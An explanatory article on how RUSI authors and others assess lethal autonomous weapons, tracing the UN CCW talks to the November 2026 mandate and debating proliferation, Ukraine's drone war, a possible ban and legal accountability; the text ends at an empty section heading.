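# The Royal United Services Institute on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN talks to regulate them

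## What is RUSI, and what are governments negotiating in Geneva?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a British defence and security think tank. Several of its authors have written about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument on the weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. RUSI's authors disagree about what such an instrument could achieve. Some think existing law is enough, while others think a ban is impractical but narrower rules might work. Others want Britain to regulate the weapons, or warn against removing the human supervisor.

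RUSI was founded in 1831. It describes itself on its website as the world's oldest defence and security think tank, and reports more than 4,000 members, 200 events in 2025 and at least 75 publicly available research reports a year. Its authors include staff researchers, outside academics and serving or retired officers. Its publications differ in depth. Occasional Papers are long research reports. The *RUSI Journal* is peer-reviewed and comes with membership. *Newsbrief*, also for members, carries short analysis, and the website commentary is quicker still, often responding to recent news. RUSI's publications ordinarily carry a notice that the views are the author's and not the institute's, so it is usually wrong to attribute their arguments to RUSI itself.

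### Which weapons count

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service for decades, shows what the argument is about. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there and compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored catalogue of signals. When one matches, it dives into the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area, the time and the catalogue, but nobody chooses the particular radar or needs to know beforehand that it is there.

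Whether the Harpy is a LAWS depends on the definition, and no treaty contains one. States have had good reason to argue over the wording, because it determines which weapons any resulting rule would cover. A broad definition includes weapons that many armed forces already own, such as naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while a narrow one may cover no existing weapon. China's 2018 position paper, for example, limited the term to weapons that nobody can switch off after launch and that keep learning on their own.

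The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of states that has worked on LAWS in Geneva since 2017, took a broader approach. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter by a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded the worry that "identify" would narrow the scope. A state could argue that whoever loaded the Harpy's catalogue had already identified the target, so the weapon fell outside the rules. To prevent this, the chair added a clause saying that a system still counts even if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

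In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a characterization by consensus, on the understanding that a formation the attackers have picked out differs from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The characterization does not exclude a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, so on that reading the Harpy is a LAWS. The United States welcomed the wording as something that had "long eluded" the group, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Italy's praise was fainter; it valued the wording for being broad enough to refine later. The title of a legal analysis, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), ends with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?"

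A second dispute is over how much control a person must have. "Meaningful human control" requires a person to understand and influence an attack enough to judge it and answer for it. The phrase is popular partly because it doesn't specify how much is enough. If a crew confines a Harpy to an hour over empty desert, against an enemy whose radars all serve air defence, they can predict fairly well what it will hit. They can predict much less over a city, where a radar may stand beside a hospital. Some would accept the limits on time and place in the desert as control, while others want a person to approve each target.

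The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, used the phrase in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urged states to act now to preserve such control. The United States has long preferred to talk of human judgment. The GGE's September report required both control and human judgment, which, according to Italy's summary, people may exercise "directly or indirectly". Russia also accepts human control, but told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide its forms and methods, which would leave each government to judge its own compliance.

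### A treaty body in which one state can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which cover weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on lethal autonomous weapons within the CCW would be a sixth protocol.

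The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. In practice a single objection defeats a proposal, so any deal is likely to rest on a low common denominator, as the Associated Press noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). A single state can also block procedural decisions. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted observers' participation. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the states met informally instead.

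Governments put up with this because the CCW includes the major military powers. India and South Korea made that point in September 2026, and South Africa, which wanted treaty negotiations, cautioned against moving them elsewhere. The case for negotiating outside the CCW rests on precedent. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, and later cluster munitions, willing states negotiated their own treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

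### From informal meetings to an agreed text

States began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then established the GGE, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which created no new obligations. The principles state, among other things, that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, applies fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. IHL includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

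In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they were still pressing for urgent rules in August 2026. The CCW's parties responded more cautiously in November 2023, telling the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes that mandate and tracks the support that followed. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70.

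The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions over 30 days of formal meetings. The text followed what diplomats call the two-part or two-tier approach. States would prohibit LAWS that nobody could use lawfully under IHL, for example because no one can predict or limit their effects. They would restrict the rest through measures such as testing, limits on how and where a weapon operates, and requirements for human judgment.

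Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which weapons to prohibit. If the treaty bans only weapons that IHL already forbids, a sceptic can fairly ask what it adds. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed also banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people. That ban would be new law, and it would rule out weapons that some armed forces may want.

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus. It covers the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, the application of IHL, human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability. Mei Ching Liu, of the Singaporean research school RSIS, had doubted that the GGE would finish. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) named the definition of these weapons and human control as key points of disagreement, and expected that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

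Reaching consensus meant leaving things out of the report. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, and did not address ethics. France was more satisfied with the result but still listed gaps: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for testing. These omissions are substantial. For example, a weapon is likely to receive new software after passing a legal review, and the report left that case for later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nonetheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

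### The Review Conference of November 2026

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres asked the conference for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported such an instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The tally is the campaign's own, but a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also put the number at nearly 100.

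Russia and the United States objected, for somewhat different reasons. Russia had told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions, and that lethal autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, expert subgroups, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply existing law. At the conference, it was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduced. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, and Britain for one with broad support.

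By Friday evening the talks had overrun and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the last night. It appeared in Magnus Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. Løvold describes a series of concessions in which a binding protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions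 and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, including the second, which was almost exactly what Guterres had asked for on Monday.

Only a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 remained. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it an achievement but conceded that it might fall short. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were putting the problem off for two more years.

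The new mandate is a modest advance on the 2023 one. The GGE previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and states must now draft the instrument itself. Its legal force is still undecided. Both the drafting and any later decision to adopt the result as a protocol still require consensus, so Russia and the United States can still block a treaty in 2028.

Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The obvious place to start is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and gives no state a veto. It has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities since 2023. These resolutions are not binding, however, and Russia and the United States could refuse to join a treaty that grew out of one.

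## Can autonomous weapons be regulated? The 2024 RUSI study

Any treaty on autonomous weapons, inside the CCW or outside it, would have to cover technology that hobbyists can buy. Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge examined that problem in RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* in February 2024. They think that LAWS will inevitably spread and that a total ban is impractical, but that governments can still control certain kinds of weapon in specific ways.

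The authors wrote for officials and officers, and asked what risks the spread of LAWS poses to Western armed forces. Between August 2022 and April 2023 they reviewed policy papers from NATO, the British government and the ICRC, research from industry and civil society, and blogs and YouTube videos about what lone inventors were building. They also interviewed three experts. They based the risk table near the end on their own judgement rather than a forecasting model. By the time the study appeared, Cranny-Evans had left RUSI's staff for a job at Helsing, a defence AI company, that included government affairs, as the author biographies disclose. Rules on autonomous weapons could affect a company like Helsing, though this doesn't discredit the argument.

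Whether this evidence supports "inevitable" depends on which weapons are meant. The study uses a broad ICRC definition of LAWS that includes weapons without AI. It covers the Harpy, which Azerbaijan, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey already had, so some spread has already happened. But three interviews and a literature review are much too thin to show how far, or how soon, weapons that recognise vehicles or people by camera will spread. The study also argues that the existence of a technology doesn't make anyone adopt it, and concludes that the future "has not been decided", which is hard to reconcile with calling the spread inevitable.

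### Adoption advantage

According to the 2024 RUSI study, armed forces and armed groups take up lethal autonomous weapons when they see an "adoption advantage", meaning a gain over the people and weapons they already have. The weapon must do the job at least as well as humans or existing weapons, cost less, and be easy enough to develop and field that the effort doesn't outweigh the gain. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the user. A militia with no artillery may accept a cruder weapon than an army with good artillery would.

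A weapon that homes on air-defence radars does well on all three counts. Its software can be simple because it only has to detect certain frequencies, and the risk to civilians is fairly low because those frequencies have few civilian uses. Without it, armed forces would have to risk expensive aircraft and their pilots, or use up scarce long-range missiles. They have also used weapons with this effect for decades, so they know how to fit them into an attack.

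A weapon that picks its targets by camera does worse. Smoke and camouflage can hide the target, and shell fragments can wreck the lens. Good imaging systems are expensive. To recognise everything it might meet, the weapon would need more training data than a small state or armed group could probably gather. It would also need more computing hardware and therefore more power, which adds weight. The 2024 RUSI study allows an exception for narrow settings. Islamic State fighters in Mosul would have needed software that recognised just two kinds of tank, because the Iraqi army had no others in the city. The Ukrainian company Saker gave its software a similarly easy task. It has to recognise a tank but not whose tank it is, because an operator directs the drone's flight.

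Even an autonomous weapon that works may add little. Russian artillery in Ukraine has landed accurate fire within five minutes of a drone finding a target. The gun still has to be loaded and elevated, and the shell takes time to land, so the authors think full automation would mainly spare the crew. But Russian artillery has not always been that fast. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, cite Ukrainian soldiers who remembered a lag of nearly three hours in 2022. An army that slow has more to gain from automation, although most of the gain would come from finding and reporting targets faster, which doesn't require a weapon that decides what to hit.

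### What the fighting in Ukraine has changed

According to the study, advanced conventional weapons still had an edge over many LAWS, though this might change. Small drones have since come to dominate the front. Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, RUSI field notes from visits in November 2024 and January 2025, attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to tactical drones. However, this is weak evidence about LAWS, because people fly most of these drones. The typical one is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target using a video feed.

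Drones had not made artillery obsolete either. Between 60 and 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Officers repeatedly told Watling and Reynolds that they needed artillery. One brigade had only four working howitzers for 18 kilometres of front, so it was using drones partly to make up for the shortage. An officer who had spent hours immobilising one tank with FPVs recalled knocking out three tanks in two minutes with five sensor-fuzed shells.

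The best argument for autonomy is that it could protect drones from jamming. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a pro-Ukrainian source who found that 43% of FPV missions ended in a hit and about 31% failed because of jamming. O'Neill and colleagues had already pointed out that the enemy can't jam a drone's radio link if the drone doesn't use one. But there are less drastic remedies. A pilot can control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, although in early 2025 this limited its range to about 10 kilometres and the cable could snag. Alternatively, the pilot can choose the target and let software steer the last stretch, a technique called terminal guidance. Neither remedy turns the drone into a LAWS, since a person still selects the target.

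*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a later RUSI paper based on Jack Watling's fieldwork, describes the front as of August 2025. It reports that pilots disliked "pixel lock", a form of terminal guidance. An experienced commander said the unit's pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". Pixel lock helped against air defences, other drones and antennas, which have fairly regular outlines, but made attacks on most other targets much less effective. This fits the 2024 study's contrast between radars and cameras quite well, except that cameras can now be used to target radars too.

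Watling's findings on the radar-homing weapon are less positive. Ukrainian units told him that "powered bombs", drones that find their own way to a target and in some cases home in on its emissions, had a low success rate and were easy to intercept. The units still wanted them if they were cheap and plentiful, because the enemy has to use up interceptors on them. A weapon can apparently have an adoption advantage even if it misses most of the time, which the study's first condition doesn't quite account for.

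The case for autonomy gets stronger further behind the front. Ukraine has used AI-enabled, semi-autonomous drones against Russian supply convoys on a large scale since late 2025, and RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) credits them with beginning to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour. Some of these drones operate more than 100 kilometres away, well beyond the reach of the fibre-optic cables used in early 2025. Terminal guidance makes them harder to stop by jamming, according to The Strategist, an Australian security policy site. The advantage of adopting autonomy for these strikes has clearly grown since 2023.

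Ukraine is also short of people. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that its frontline units operate at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Pilots are scarce and an attack drone can cost as little as $400, so a commander might accept a less accurate weapon if it kept pilots alive. Even so, full autonomy remains rare. One weapon that comes close is the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot.

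A more troubling case came on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage, along with drones from other attacks, and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which drew on a New York Times report. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. The finding about AI targeting comes from one side in the war, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. O'Neill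 and colleagues had noted an Nvidia computer in a captured Lancet, a Russian attack drone, and correctly expected that sanctions would not keep such chips out altogether.

The 2024 study was probably also right that a weapon's value depends on the military force around it. Noah Sylvia argued in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026) that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data.

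### Three classes of weapon and how to control them

O'Neill and colleagues think it is a mistake to debate LAWS as if they were all one kind of weapon. They sort LAWS into three classes, which differ in who can get them, how much harm they could do and what might restrain their users.

**Minimum viable product** systems are improvised from commercial parts and free software. The study's example is a cat flap that stays locked when a camera detects the cat carrying prey. One owner built it with an open-source image-recognition program, while another learned to code to make one. A fighter could train similar software on an occupying army's vehicles. The study therefore rates the risk of spread as very high, especially among armed groups, criminals and weaker armies. It is less consistent about impact, which it rates as medium in the introduction but later as generally low for small-scale use.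 These weapons are fragile, and a group that bought thousands of drones would attract attention. But large numbers could trouble Western forces, and a single one might be enough for an assassination. According to the study, governments probably cannot regulate access to the technology. It proposes clear public statements of what is unacceptable, backed by criminal law on using or selling it.

**Military off-the-shelf** systems, such as the Harpy, come ready-made from arms manufacturers. With some others, it is hard to tell how much the weapon does alone. The Chinese company Ziyan reportedly sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2 drone, which can search for and identify targets, but an operator may be able to halt the mission. A UN report claimed that Turkey's Kargu had attacked fleeing targets autonomously in Libya, but others disputed this. The 2024 RUSI study rates these systems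 as highly likely to spread, though slightly less so than improvised weapons, and rates their impact as greater. It describes Iran as arguably the worst risk because it arms groups such as the Houthis in Yemen.

Governments own most off-the-shelf systems, which makes control easier. IHL already holds states to account for how they use weapons, and export controls can limit sales. The study recommends extending those controls to semi-autonomous weapons, because a buyer might remove the step at which a human approves the attack. Ukraine's experience supports this recommendation. A drone with terminal guidance already carries a camera, a computer and software that can steer it into a target, so letting it choose the target may take only a fairly small change. However, the resold Nvidia computer shows that export controls have limits and that improvised and state weapons may share parts.

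**Boutique** systems cost billions to develop, and only a few states can build them. Examples include the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel designed to track submarines. They are the least likely to spread. The study predicts that their owners will keep the technology to themselves, since sharing it would give away their advantage. Boutique systems are also potentially the most destabilising, because a government that feared a sudden attack on its nuclear weapons would have less time to think and more reason to act first.

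This is the weakest of the proposed controls because it restrains potential buyers but not the owners, the ones who could start a nuclear crisis. Secrecy could even make matters worse, since the authors warn that rivals who know little about a weapon may misjudge its purpose. Their own historical parallel suggests that a treaty would be better. Washington and Moscow once agreed to limit their missile defences because those defences threatened the nuclear balance, and that treaty lasted until the United States withdrew.

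### Would a ban work?

The 2024 RUSI study calls a total ban impractical because states have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, civilian products contain the same technology, the weapons vary widely, and armed forces expect advantages from them. It also notes that India, Israel and Russia said during the 2023 talks that they would not agree to a legal instrument. Their refusal makes a ban unlikely in a body that needs consensus, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail among states that wanted one.

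The argument from civilian technology is more fundamental, but it mainly counts against a ban on possession. No inspector could track every camera and processor, but a treaty can still ban the use of a weapon made from widely available parts. The study recalls Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent that one member had learned to make from library books and a university education. States had banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 and later banned chemical weapons altogether, although the chemistry was available in libraries. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers likewise bans the use and transfer of those weapons but does not ban other lasers. For improvised LAWS, the study proposes public norms and criminal law, which also work mainly by making certain conduct unacceptable.

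The use of an autonomous weapon is harder to prove than the use of gas. Sarin leaves chemical traces, but a drone strike on a vehicle could look the same whether a pilot or the drone's software chose the target. Investigators may need the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and the accused state can dispute what they find. A ban on use would therefore be hard to enforce, but it could still influence what armies buy and what manufacturers are willing to sell.

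The idea of adoption advantage also suggests that the easiest ban to get would be on weapons armies have little use for. Watling's pilots found software poor at hitting anything without a regular outline, which presumably includes people. If so, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would deprive armed forces of relatively little now, but of more as recognition improves. O'Neill and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their framework.

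Most states aren't asking for a total ban. The study counts 90 that supported a binding instrument combining prohibitions with regulation. Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, complains of a "ban or bust" mentality in which states must either negotiate a binding treaty or give up. He reports in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) that policymakers are weighing many options. They disagree about how restrictive the rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether treaties, political commitments or further talks would do most to change behaviour. Some fear that a modest deal would prevent a better one, while others would accept guidance on existing law as a first step.

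This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the failure of a total ban rules out regulation. It is a weaker reply to O'Neill and colleagues, whose three classes already support partial measures. Blanchard also admits that a franker debate could reveal more disagreement and make a deal harder to reach. The November 2026 mandate keeps most of these options open.

### Rules on outcomes or on the human role

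O'Neill and colleagues expect rules about specific uses and outcomes to succeed more often than rules about the human role. They argue that someone always decides to buy and deploy a weapon, so there is always a person to hold responsible. They also argue that an attack may be lawful whatever part a human played in it, if commanders have properly considered the effects on civilians. States could test whether existing law is adequate for particular weapons in particular situations. O'Neill and colleagues want armed forces to lead this work, because they run the targeting process and write the requirements for new weapons.

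The two kinds of rule are hard to separate. The outcome of a Harpy attack depends heavily on the limits that its crew set beforehand, and setting those limits is part of the human role. The authors themselves give sensible advice about the human role when they suggest that armed forces could let people choose targets in real time and automate other parts of the process, since weapons that choose their own targets make engagements less predictable.

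The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same study. In a statement to the GGE on 5 March 2024, it quoted the finding that the means to build a basic LAWS are widely available, and argued that states should urgently define what human control requires. Otherwise, it warned, they might settle for "nominal human control", in which an operator defers to the machine's suggestions. This is a real danger with software such as Ukraine's Avengers, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Tired analysts may approve suggestions that they cannot properly check. This supports the GCSP's demand for a precise standard, but it also supports the doubts raised in the RUSI study, because an army could obey a rule requiring human approval without anyone exercising much judgment.

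The talks have since gone somewhat against the study's prediction. The GGE's September 2026 report kept human judgment and control, but the November mandate lost its prohibitions and restrictions. States found it easier to agree on the human role than on what to forbid, perhaps because they had left that role so open to interpretation.

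## Is new law needed, and must a human control each attack?

O'Neill and colleagues thought a total ban impractical but still wanted some new rules. In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, a 2026 *RUSI Journal* article, Dear and Pacholska want no new rules. They think existing law already holds people to account when they delegate lethal force to machines. But Paddy Walker, a RUSI associate fellow and former cavalry officer, wants commanders to have new legal duties and worries about what happens to command when nobody supervises the weapon.

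### The case against new law

According to RUSI's summary of the article, Dear and Pacholska start from the idea that international law is technology-neutral, so IHL applies whatever tools people use. A commander who delegates force to a machine must still obey IHL and is still accountable. They conclude that existing law is sufficient for military uses of "narrow" AI, which performs particular tasks, and that governments therefore need no new laws or guiding principles. In their view, governments also need not discuss LAWS or decision-support systems, which suggest targets or plans to people. Dear and Pacholska would rather the UN discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and the law on when states may go to war.

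Hardly anyone disputes the starting point. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, it also appears in a General Assembly resolution, the GGE's reports and the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on LAWS. Dear and Pacholska consider the GGE's guiding principles unnecessary, but the principles are largely consistent with their view.

It is harder to show that existing law is enough than to show that it applies. A law requiring careful driving applies to every new kind of car, but it may leave drivers and courts unsure what careful driving means in a car that steers itself.

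In April 2023, Keith Dear explained in evidence to a House of Lords committee why he thought the old rules were adequate. He was then a managing director at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, and spoke in a personal capacity. Before that, he had spent 18 years as an intelligence officer and had advised the prime minister on science and technology. He now runs Cassi, an AI strategy start-up, according to *Dr Keith Dear*, a profile by his Cambridge college, Clare Hall. Running an AI company gives him an interest in how governments regulate AI, but he told the peers that he had proposed part of this approach while still a regular officer.

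In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Dear proposed measuring how often people make targeting errors in particular scenarios and then giving machines the same test. If the machine attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, he thought it would be unethical not to delegate the decision to it. He suggested that a grieving parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for leaving a decision to a person when a machine would have made it better.

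In Dear's view, accountability would work much as it does with soldiers. When a soldier acts badly, the armed forces ask who selected and trained that person. For a machine, they would ask whether the commander had checked its training data and understood its limits. Dear argued that, with legal frameworks, "we just need to apply the old ones more rigorously", but accepted that commanders would have some new questions to ask, such as whether anyone had tested how an enemy might manipulate the software.

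Other witnesses saw problems with the comparison. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said that a swarm of 10,000 drones has no human equivalent to be measured against. He added that IHL combines a right to life with a willingness to weigh numbers of deaths, and he saw no straightforward way to code that tension. Courtney Bowman, of the software company Palantir, thought that machines could make quantitative assessments but that people should make the value judgements the law requires.

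An error rate also doesn't measure mercy. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the same committee about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alley. The marines raised their guns, saw that the men were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so a machine that opened fire might have made no error by Dear's test. But James Black, of the research organisation RAND Europe, reminded the peers that soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and that a few commit war crimes.

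### Who is responsible when the software misreads civilians?

Magdalena Pacholska worked through a similar case in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), before she wrote with Dear. She was then at the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, and had advised the Polish armed forces on law. She imagines an army base whose automatic defence system can fire on people. It looks for anyone who is carrying a weapon, has come within a set distance and ignores warnings. One night armed men attack a nearby village. The villagers flee towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and don't stop when the lights and loudspeakers come on.

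In one version of the story, the commander asks human sentries to check, and they also think the villagers are hostile, so the commander authorises the system to fire. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that this breaks no law, provided the commander took every feasible precaution. Her legal support includes a 2005 ruling in which the commission judging claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for evidence of intent when shelling had destroyed civilian property. She calls such support modest, and some scholars think that an attack on civilians breaks the rule even if it is an honest mistake. If Pacholska is right, neither the commander nor the state is legally responsible for the deaths, though the government may offer compensation. She accepts that this is a gap in responsibility, but it would exist even if the base had no AI and the sentries had made the mistake alone.

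In the other version, the system fires without asking anyone. Pacholska finds a clear breach, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's wrong was using such a weapon. The state is also responsible, because the commander is part of its armed forces, and it could not avoid that responsibility by blaming the machine. Nobody has to prove that the state intended the deaths.

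Many real cases would be less clear. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to hunt armoured vehicles, and two hours later it destroys a bus full of civilians that its software has misread. Nobody checked the bus, but the commander may have studied the area, and the weapon may have performed well in similar conditions. Under existing law, the legality of the attack depends on whether the commander took all feasible precautions and could foresee that the weapon would attack only lawful targets. The state would be responsible for a careless launch, but after a careful one it could plead an honest mistake or a technical fault. Lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical fault as a breach, though Pacholska herself warned that it could be troublesome to put every failure of military AI in that category. A war crimes conviction would be even harder to secure, because the crime of directing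 an attack against civilians requires intent.

Pacholska's 2022 article makes a narrower claim than the 2026 one. She argued that AI creates no special problem for state responsibility, but she found "pre-existing systemic shortcomings" in IHL and called for more research on mistakes. She also suggested an adjustment for weapons that could change their own rules beyond a set framework, though she noted that none existed. The state would answer for such a weapon directly, as it does for its officials, so that a commander need not take the blame for a machine that had passed its tests. The two articles are compatible because the later one limits its claim to narrow AI. But if the law already deals poorly with honest mistakes, software that commanders can't fully understand could make such mistakes more common and harder to judge.

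### What a new rule would add

At a hearing in June 2023, Richard Moyes, who co-ordinated the Stop Killer Robots coalition, proposed a practical rule requiring users to understand a weapon well enough to know what will trigger it, and to limit how long and over what area it operates (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He accepted that people could read these duties as simply a way to apply existing law.

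In the case of the bus, such a rule would replace a general argument about feasible precautions with more specific questions, such as whether the commander knew what the software would identify as an armoured vehicle, and why the weapon was free to search for two hours. A commander with no good answers would have broken the rule, even if the mistake was honest. The rule could also help before any launch, by giving armies a reason not to buy weapons whose triggers their own officers couldn't understand.

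Dear and Pacholska could reply that a competent military lawyer already asks these questions, and Dear's own checks are fairly similar. The main difference is that Dear leaves each state to apply them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires parties to review new weapons for legality, but few seem to do so. Lord Browne, a member of the committee, put the number at eight out of 174. Sharkey thought only about 12 countries were capable of such reviews. Moyes complained that the reviews are often secret, so states cannot build a common standard from them. This is a good reason to agree on an international standard, but a treaty that let states keep their reviews secret would leave much of the problem unsolved.

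Sharkey also doubted that anyone could review an autonomous weapon properly. Developers can test it on new examples, but these resemble the ones it was trained on, while a battlefield keeps producing situations that nobody anticipated. Dear's comparison of error rates faces the same objection, because a machine that beats soldiers in a simulator may do worse against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Still, testing can catch some dangers. Sharkey described a system that located snipers by sound and could shoot back, but it also responded to ricochets and might have shot friendly troops. He said that nobody had deployed it for that reason.

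Moyes also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as did the ICRC. He argued that whether someone is a lawful target depends on context, not physical features, so even a person carrying a gun may not be one. Pacholska's villagers illustrate this, since their machetes helped lead the system to mistake them for attackers. Moyes said sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, though nobody was using them that way. When Lord Hamilton asked whether he would still ban them if North Korea built the same thing, Moyes said he thought he would. He conceded that such guns would be militarily useful, as anti-personnel landmines are.

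The ban would forbid the system that fires on the villagers unprompted, but it would not save them in the version with the sentries, where people approved the attack and made the same mistake as the software. Human control gives someone a chance to notice an error, though perhaps only a small one in the dark, with people running towards the base.

Moyes accepted missile defences that fire without a person approving each shot, because their users control them effectively in other ways. Whether a human must control "each attack" depends partly on what counts as one attack. A commander who launches a weapon that hunts for hours may need to weigh the risk to civilians only once if the launch is a single attack, but someone must weigh it for each strike if every strike is a separate attack. Walker told the committee that control should mean limits on time and area and a single target, not "a rolling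 target". Taken literally, this is much stricter than Moyes's proposal, because it would rule out a drone that destroys one vehicle and then looks for another, even over an empty desert.

### What happens to command without supervision

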